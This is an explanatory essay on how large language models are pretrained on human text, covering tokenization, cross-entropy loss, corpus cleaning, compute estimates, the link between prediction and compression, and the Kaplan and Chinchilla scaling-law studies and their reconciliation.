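# Scaling pretraining on human-written text: what it achieves, what it costs and how it compares with human learning

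## How a language model is pretrained on human text

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network predicts the next piece of text across trillions of words, most of them written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all started this way. A pretrained model learns what it knows of grammar, geography and Python because that knowledge helps it predict text, and nobody programs it in.

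Since 2018 developers have scaled this procedure up enormously, and some researchers expect further scaling to lead to general intelligence. Others object to the price, or point out that a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as many words. Both sides refer to tokens, loss and compute, so this section defines them first.

### From a sentence to a loss

A neural network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "I really like chocolate" into tokens and replaces each token with its position in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, and rare words are split into pieces. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text into a new entry, until the list is long enough. *K2-Horizon* (2026),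 the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 entries for all but the smallest model. The K2 team built it from about 25 gigabytes of text and made nearly a quarter of that text Arabic, so that Arabic would not be split into needlessly many tokens.

An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a corpus in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens. The ratio depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Token counts therefore give only a rough comparison between corpora.

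Suppose each of our four words is one token. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. The layers multiply the numbers by parameters and, in a step called "attention", mix in information from earlier tokens. The network then outputs one probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Only the probability of the token that came next counts towards the score. Sebastian Raschka uses the same sentence to explain the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). The probabilities below are invented.

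| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 9.90, and dividing by four gives 2.48. That average is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In symbols, for a text of n tokens:

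loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

The exponential of minus the loss converts it back into a probability. Here e^−2.48 is about 0.084, so the geometric mean of the four probabilities the model gave the actual tokens is about 8.4%. Their ordinary average is 17%. The geometric mean is lower because the model made one confident mistake, and the very low probability it gave that token reduces the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. Here it is about 12, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

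Next, a calculation called the backward pass works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The training program then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If this raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.04 and leaves the probabilities of the text's other words unchanged, the loss falls to 2.30 and the average probability rises to 10%. The loss cannot reach zero over text in general, because many words other than "chocolate" could follow "I really like". The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss.

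In practice, each nudge draws on far more than a sentence. The largest K2-Horizon model took in 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens at each step, about 34 million tokens, and its pretraining ran for 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens in total. As *K2-Horizon* puts it, "each token is a label for the context before it", so the text itself supplies the correct answer for each prediction. Pretraining can use so much text because nobody has to label it first.

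A model with that vocabulary that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of ln 250,624, or 12.4. Late in its first phase of pretraining, the K2-Horizon flagship had a loss of about 0.9, which corresponds to an average probability of 41% for the correct token. The loss once rose to 18, worse than random guessing, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy. A loss of 0.9 means little by itself, because an equally good model would have a different loss with a different tokenizer or a different mix of text, and code and worked mathematics make up a large share of that corpus. To compare losses across tokenizers, the K2 team converts them to bits per byte by dividing by ln 2 and then by the average number of bytes in a token.

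### What goes into the corpus

Most pretraining text comes from the web through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public pages. Most of the raw archive is unusable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI cleaned the text for its open models. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed pages with addresses on spam and adult blocklists, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion.

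They then removed duplicates. Crawlers visit the same sites repeatedly and sites copy one another, so exact copies alone made up 67% of the remaining documents. After removing these, they removed near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and then long passages that recurred across the collection. In the end, 9.7 billion documents remained, just under 4% of the original number. Training on a second copy of a page takes as much compute as training on the first and adds much less, and earlier research that Ettinger and colleagues cite found that deduplication helps a model learn more from each token.

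Developers also filter text for quality, which is harder to define than duplication. Ettinger's team trained a small classifier to score pages by their resemblance to examples of good text, including answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team then sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each, dropped the lowest tiers and included text from the best up to seven times. The Japanese project described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) had an existing language model rate documents, then trained a smaller, cheaper model on the ratings, following a recipe that selects for educational value. The human text in a corpus is therefore a heavily selected sample of what people write, weighted towards clear explanation.

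Web pages made up about 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6%, program code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. The K2-Horizon collection also includes out-of-copyright books, court opinions, patents, biomedical papers, the proceedings of the European Parliament and old chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. Such collections can also contain exam questions, and a model trained on the answers gets a misleadingly high score. The K2 team found and removed 197,149 matches with test questions.

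Pretraining corpora in 2026 range from under ten trillion tokens to nearly fifty trillion. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports a corpus of 8.2 trillion. Four of the six K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words, for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Xiaomi reports 48 trillion tokens for its MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

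About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2-Horizon corpus are synthetic data, text that other models produced, including step-by-step solutions to 250 million mathematics problems. Nobody checked most of those solutions. The K2 team argues that a wrong answer such as "2+2=5" is one bad label in a document with thousands of good ones, and that strict checking would throw out the good ones too and make the corpus less varied. The argument makes sense for pretraining, because the loss measures how well the model fits the text and not whether the text is true. Because of synthetic data, a 2026 model also learns some human text indirectly, through models that were trained on it.

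### How much computation training takes

Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. A widely used rule gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, derives it from the sizes of the matrices. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. In the backward pass, it calculates how the loss depends on the parameter, so that it can adjust the parameter, and how the loss depends on the incoming number, so that the layer below can calculate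 its own adjustments. Each of these calculations takes one multiplication and one addition, which brings the total to six.

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, whose layers hold many alternative blocks of parameters. A small router picks a few blocks for each token, 8 out of 192 in the K2-Horizon flagship. The other blocks do no arithmetic for that token, so their parameters don't count as active.

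DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give an answer about 33 times too high. The table applies the same rule to other open models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
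|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 376 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 36 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10^23 |

The K2-Horizon flagship took half the compute of its sibling with less than a tenth of the parameters.

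The rule leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the square of the sequence length. According to How To Scale Your Model, these comparisons add about one eighth to the rest of the computation in a typical network that represents each token as 8,192 numbers and reads 8,192 tokens at a time. They exceed the rest only when sequences are longer than about 64,000 tokens. Developers do most pretraining on short sequences, so the rule is a good approximation.

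Compute also equals the speed of the hardware multiplied by the time it runs, as the research group EleutherAI writes in its version of the formula. This allows a rough check. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Dividing 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP by that chip time gives an average of about 300 trillion operations per second from each chip, including time lost to crashes and restarts.

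These numbers have grown very fast. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters and took about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP to train. Two years later, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 400,000 times as much as GPT-1. Total parameter counts have since risen to as many as 2.8 trillion, in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026), but only 104 billion of those are active for each token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these figures for their leading models.

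### Base models and assistants

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a reward. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model this way for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

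Pretraining takes most of the resources. Ettinger and colleagues attribute over 90% of the compute for Olmo 3, and about 47 of the 56 days, to the base model. According to Raschka, a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, post-training helps it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, or "harness", lets it apply the knowledge.

The boundary between pretraining and later training has become blurry. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on more carefully chosen text. They usually still call the result a base model. In *K2-Horizon*, the mid-training text includes instructions, conversations and records of software agents at work, and nearly 17% of the pretraining corpus already consists of worked solutions with the reasoning written out. After mid-training, and before any reinforcement learning, the flagship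 model scored 92.5% on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Four finished models from other developers scored between 85.8% and 91.8% in the same comparison. Because the flagship trained on this specially chosen text, its score does not show what a model can achieve by predicting ordinary human text alone.

### Three meanings of "efficient"

Someone who calls pretraining wasteful could mean that it uses too much data, too much computation, or too much electricity and money. Pretraining can be wasteful in one of these ways without being wasteful in the others, and this happens more often than one might expect.

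A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less text to reach a given level of skill, and more compute-efficient if it needs fewer operations. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient, reaching the same loss after fewer tokens, though each token takes more arithmetic. On a fixed compute budget, they got the lowest loss by training a very large model and stopping well before it had finished improving. Two models in the K2-Horizon family have similar sample efficiency but very different compute efficiency. The 32B and 36B models trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens, but the 36B model has about one seventh of the active parameters and so needed about one seventh of the compute. At the end of pretraining, it scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than the 32B model on four standard tests.

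The energy use and cost of pretraining depend on things outside the model, such as the chips, the cooling and chip rental prices. Ettinger's team estimated the cost of its 56 days at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. At $3, the same computation on the same text would have cost over $4 million.

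## Why predicting text might produce intelligence

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence from one simpler process, "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor) on a very large corpus". A network that predicts text well can also compress it well. The corpus is much too large for the network to store, so memorising passages helps only up to a point. To compress the text further, the argument goes, the network has to learn the regularities that produced it, including facts about the world, the rules of arithmetic and what the writers were trying to achieve.

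The link between prediction and compression is a theorem. The conclusion about facts and intentions is more of a bet, though a plausible one.

### Prediction as compression

In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so likely messages get short codes. He also showed that no lossless code does better on average. Arithmetic coding comes within two bits of this limit for a whole text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how to combine arithmetic coding with a language model.

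The sender and the receiver run identical copies of the model. The sender takes the numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them among all the tokens in the vocabulary, making each token's share as wide as its probability. The share of the actual token becomes the new range, which the sender divides in the same way for the next token. With the probabilities invented earlier for "I really like chocolate", the ranges might be:

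| Token | Probability | Range after this token |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| really | 0.05 | 0.420 to 0.425 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.4200 to 0.4225 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 0.42100 to 0.42105 |

Any number in the last range identifies the sentence, and the 16 binary digits 0110101111001000 are enough to specify one. The receiver makes the same divisions and recovers the sentence token by token, at each step picking the token whose share contains the number. At the usual eight bits per character, the sentence would take 184 bits.

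The width of the last range is the product of the four probabilities, 0.00005, so the ideal code length is −log₂ 0.00005, or 14.3 bits. This equals the summed loss from the earlier example, 9.90, divided by ln 2. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the code, so developers who minimise loss are training a compressor. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.04, for example, the ideal code gets exactly one bit shorter.

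One can also turn a compressor into a predictor, by giving the highest probability to the next character that lengthens the compressed file least. But *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that next-token predictors are equivalent only to compressors whose compressed files sort in the same order as the original texts. This restriction matters if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist.

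Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate. Suppose a text gives the product first and then the two primes. A compressor with access to the whole text can store the primes and recompute the product. A next-token predictor needs bits to encode the product and then, unless it can factor large numbers, more bits to encode the primes.

Language models are very good compressors. Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia archive to 32.3% of the original size with the common program gzip, 23.0% with the stronger LZMA2, and 8.3% with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Chinchilla had trained on text, yet it compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size (the paper gives both 43.4% and 48.0%), compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It also compressed recorded speech more than the audio format FLAC did.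 Its parameters stayed fixed during compression, so it must have picked up the patterns from the 2,048 bytes it was given.

A much smaller network, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the photographs. A network that compresses one kind of data well may therefore compress another badly.

### Too much text to memorise

These percentages leave out the size of the model. The receiver needs a copy of Chinchilla, whose parameters take up 140 gigabytes. If they are included, the compressed Wikipedia is 140 times as large as the original. The omission matters for the argument because a network with enough parameters could get a perfect score by storing the text.

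One way to rule out that trick is to make the network predict each passage before training on it. *tufazip* (He, 2026) did this with the same billion bytes. The decoder repeats the training as it decodes, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the finished parameters. The total, including the decoder and a small pretrained network to start from, was 105.39 megabytes, or 10.5% of the original.

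In a single pass through a pretraining corpus, the network likewise predicts each passage before it has trained on it. It is also far too small to store the whole corpus. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At roughly four bytes per token, its 21.9 trillion training tokens come to about 88 terabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the model. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would be over a hundred times larger than the model. Networks do memorise some passages, especially ones that recur often.

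A network will predict text better if it can reproduce some of the calculation, knowledge and planning that went into producing it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million ways to write a sum of two four-digit numbers. Storing every answer would take a great deal of space, while one procedure for adding digits and carrying covers them all. The paper's other example is a conversation between two physicists, in which the next word can depend on physics. Similarly, the next sentence of a lawyer's letter depends on what the lawyer wants from the recipient.

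### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The mathematical background comes from Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal predictor in 1964. It considers every program that could predict the text and combines their predictions, giving a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. A program that is ten bits shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight. As the text goes on, programs that predict badly lose influence. If S is the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to a text, and q is the probability that some other computable predictor gives to it, then

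−log₂ S(text) ≤ −log₂ q(text) + ℓ(q)

Here ℓ(q) is the length of the other predictor's program. If a 10,000-bit program models the process that generates the text, Solomonoff's predictor will use at most 10,000 more bits than that program to encode the text, even over trillions of tokens.

Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, extended this to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which predicts in this way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in He). Prediction is a large part of this ability, because an agent has to foresee what its actions will do. But the definition is about agents, and a base model only continues text.

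He also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. A model that needs trillions of tokens could do well by Legg and Hutter's definition but badly by Chollet's.

### Where trained networks fall short of the theory

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no procedure can tell in general which programs will ever finish. Pretraining makes small adjustments to one network of fixed size instead of searching through all programs. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes pretrained models as approximations of their training data, whose detail depends on the network's capacity and numerical precision and on how well the training algorithm works. The theorem guarantees nothing about such an approximation, so training may never find a short program that explains the text,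 even if one exists.

Networks can also lower their loss with shallow cues. A network that can't add can still guess from the leading digits of "2534 + 7261 =" that the answer has four digits and begins with 9, which leaves only 1,000 possibilities. Getting the answer exactly right would save about ten more bits, so training still rewards learning addition, but only on the few tokens where sums appear. Gzip removes two thirds of Wikipedia mostly by finding repeated strings, which requires no understanding of the text. Anything deeper that Chinchilla has learned must show up in the gap between LZMA2's 23% and Chinchilla's 8.3%, and a better command of grammar and spelling must account for some of that gap too.

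The loss is an average, so it doesn't show which regularities a network has learned. Two models with the same loss could differ in their ability at chemistry, chess or French. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models which compress better tend to score better on tests. However, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that open-weight models also become more capable over time at a fixed loss.

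### Does text carry meaning?

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text can teach a system what words mean. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at spotting patterns, but has never seen anything on land, taps the cable. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well, but then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

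Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus receives only the words. Bender and Koller similarly argue that a learner that reads Java programs without seeing their inputs or outputs cannot work out what the programs do when they run.

The octopus, however, has very little text to learn from. A web corpus contains accounts of bear attacks, instructions for making spears, physics textbooks, and programs printed next to their output. People wrote these things because of what they had seen and done, so the text contains a lot of information about the world, and a model can compress the text better by extracting that information. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the thought experiment has turned out to be a poor prediction of what text-trained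 systems would be able to do.

The claim about meaning is harder to refute. If meaning requires a connection to the world that text cannot supply, then neither good advice nor a low loss proves understanding. Learning from text also has a limit that doesn't depend on how one defines meaning. If two different states of the world would lead people to write exactly the same text, no learner can use that text to tell them apart. This probably matters more for tying a knot than for proving a theorem.

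### Can a learner of human text surpass people?

If 70% of the people who answer a question online make the same mistake, a perfect predictor would give that mistake a probability of 70%, and its loss would rise if it favoured the correct answer instead. So it seems that pretraining can at best produce a faithful imitation of people, including their errors. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to learning from text altogether because he thinks a learner needs to see the results of its own actions.

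But the corpus has millions of authors. The next page could be by a chemist, a tax lawyer or a Portuguese poet, and predicting them all requires knowledge that no single person has. Different writers' mistakes can also cancel out. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than any of the players it had learned from. Different players blunder in different positions, so always choosing the most probable move avoids many individual errors. This only works when the errors differ, so it wouldn't help with the shared 70% mistake.

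Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in 2023 that someone can easily publish a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Predicting the factors requires factoring each product, which is much harder than multiplying the primes to write the list. Similarly, a chemist can write down the result of an experiment after watching it happen, but a predictor has to work it out in advance.

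I think this answers the claim that the training objective stops rewarding improvement at the human level. It doesn't show that a network will get past that level. Training is unlikely to find a way to factor large numbers, for example, however much that would reduce the loss. A base model may also have knowledge that it doesn't use. For example, if a text reads like the work of a careless student, the most probable continuation contains careless mistakes. Assistants that outperform people don't show that pretraining alone can take a network past the human level, because they have also been through reinforcement learning.

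### Why loss might fall as a power law

The argument so far gives no reason to expect steady progress, but in experiments loss falls smoothly as networks grow. It follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same percentage. Individual abilities can still appear quite suddenly. Michaud and colleagues, building on earlier work by Hutter, proposed a theory that explains both patterns.

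They suppose that networks learn in discrete units, or "quanta". A unit could be a fact, a small algorithm or a skill such as continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most frequently useful units first. The share of predictions that the k-th unit helps with falls as a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose also that every unit lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. A network that has learned the first n units then pays extra only on the predictions that need the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the missing units gives

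loss − irreducible loss ∝ n^−α

If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls as a power law in network size with exponent α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each unit, and each new unit is rarer than the last, n grows only as the number of examples to the power 1/(α+1). The loss then falls as a power law in the amount of text with exponent α/(α+1), so adding text helps a little less than adding parameters.

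Michaud's team measured an exponent of 0.083 on six language models of different sizes. With that value, the tenth unit is useful about one twelfth as often as the first. A network that had learned a thousand units would still have 54% of the removable loss left. After a million units it would have 30%, and after a billion, 17%. If the theory is right, there is always more to learn, and each further reduction of the same size requires learning more units than the last.

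The researchers first tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits was odd or even. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, but the average loss over all of them followed a smooth power law. So the mechanism can work, at least on data the researchers designed to suit it.

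The evidence from real language is weaker. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so each of these tokens would have to depend on several units. To look for the units directly, the team took 10,000 tokens that a very small model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly each would change the model's parameters in training. The theory predicts that group size should fall with rank with a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the prediction but also with a value of α five times as large as the measured one. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is "probably" that everything a model learns is discrete. They also point out that larger networks learn more from each example, which their theory leaves out.

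In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task, so a sudden drop in loss doesn't have to mean that the learning was sudden. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) questions the assumption that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, since this holds only for the simplest training algorithm. In its alternative "Domino" model, networks learn skills one after another at a steady pace, which gives a different exponent.

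Other theories don't rely on discrete skills. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to the network's design. A network has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and this interference shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token. From these two measurements, with no adjustable parameters, they predict the exponent for loss as the amount of training text grows. The prediction closely matched networks trained on two small collections, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. I find this more convincing than the evidence from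 grouping tokens, because the formula could easily have given the wrong number. But it doesn't explain why language has these statistics. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), which derives scaling laws from the way vocabulary and information grow with the length of a text, leaves much the same question open.

### What theory cannot settle

Even a perfect formula for the loss wouldn't be enough to predict what a model can do at a given loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's loss scale. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text, but this frequency is very hard to estimate for an ability like planning a research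 project.

The skills people care about most may also have little effect on the loss. Suppose a skill helps with one token in ten million and lowers the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.0000005, too little to notice on a graph. A model could gain or lose many such skills without any visible change in its loss.

Researchers also can't tell from theory alone whether ordinary training will find the regularities in human text, or how much text and compute it will need. They have to train networks of different sizes and measure what happens.

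## Experiments on model size, text and compute

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiments that made scaling a deliberate strategy. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's loss on text kept out of training. The loss fell as a power law in parameters, text and compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply. The network's shape had little effect by comparison, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent for a given number of parameters.

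| Tenfold increase in | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, split in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

The researchers saw no sign of these trends levelling off, though they knew that the loss would have to flatten out before it reached zero. A developer could therefore train a few cheap models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying for it.

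They also worked out how to split a compute budget between model size and training text. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens only as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2021 DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.1 per parameter.

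### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training text.

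"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, the researchers trained each size of model on four different amounts of text and noted which size had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each, with larger models seeing fewer tokens. For each budget, an intermediate size had the lowest loss, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text. Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

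The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 in the three methods, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The first two methods gave a best ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

To test this, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher had used. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a lower loss on every part of The Pile, a varied collection of text, but the team gave this less weight because Chinchilla was more likely to have seen some of the test text in training.

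Kaplan's split is now obsolete, and most developers in 2026 train on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, mainly to make their models cheaper to run. But the rule is still the usual reference point, and people describe models by how far they depart from it.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann's team blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run, so a model judged early in the schedule had not yet benefited from the lower rate.

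This turned out to be a minor cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and then corrected one thing at a time, in over 900 training runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
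| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run's own length | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, with a constant rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The output layer, which produces the probabilities, accounts for about 10% of the computation in a large model but about 90% in the smallest ones. Leaving it out greatly understated the size and computation of small models, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with the compute budget than it does. The warm-up, at about 1.6 billion tokens, was also longer than the best training run for many small models. In the last row, the exponent matches Hoffmann's even though the learning rate was never lowered.

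Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by starting instead from the Chinchilla formula. They left out the vocabulary parameters and simulated models as small as Kaplan's, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary. The two papers weigh the causes differently, but both attribute most of the disagreement to how the earlier team measured and trained small models. Hoffmann's split was the right one at the sizes developers care about.

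### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the text, and so the number of training steps, is finite. A and B set how large these terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants (E, A, B, α and β) come from fitting the formula to measured losses.

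The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading the position and colour of each dot in a chart from the original paper. They refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research institute Epoch AI.

| Constant | Original | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
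| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The DeepMind researchers later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β to 0.28 in the paper made the published fit worse. The published error bars were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

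The error was more than cosmetic. Take a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what Chinchilla took. Since compute is about 6ND, the parameters and tokens must multiply to 9.8 × 10^22, and any increase in one has to come out of the other. The loss is lowest where a 1% increase in parameters lowers the first penalty by exactly as much as the matching cut in text raises the second:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

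Solving this together with 6ND = C gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

With the refitted constants, the first factor is 0.120 and the exponent on C/6 is 0.513. The best model has 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion training tokens, or 18 per parameter, which is almost the same as DeepMind's Chinchilla. The original constants give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, which disagree with both Chinchilla and the results of the other two methods in the same paper.

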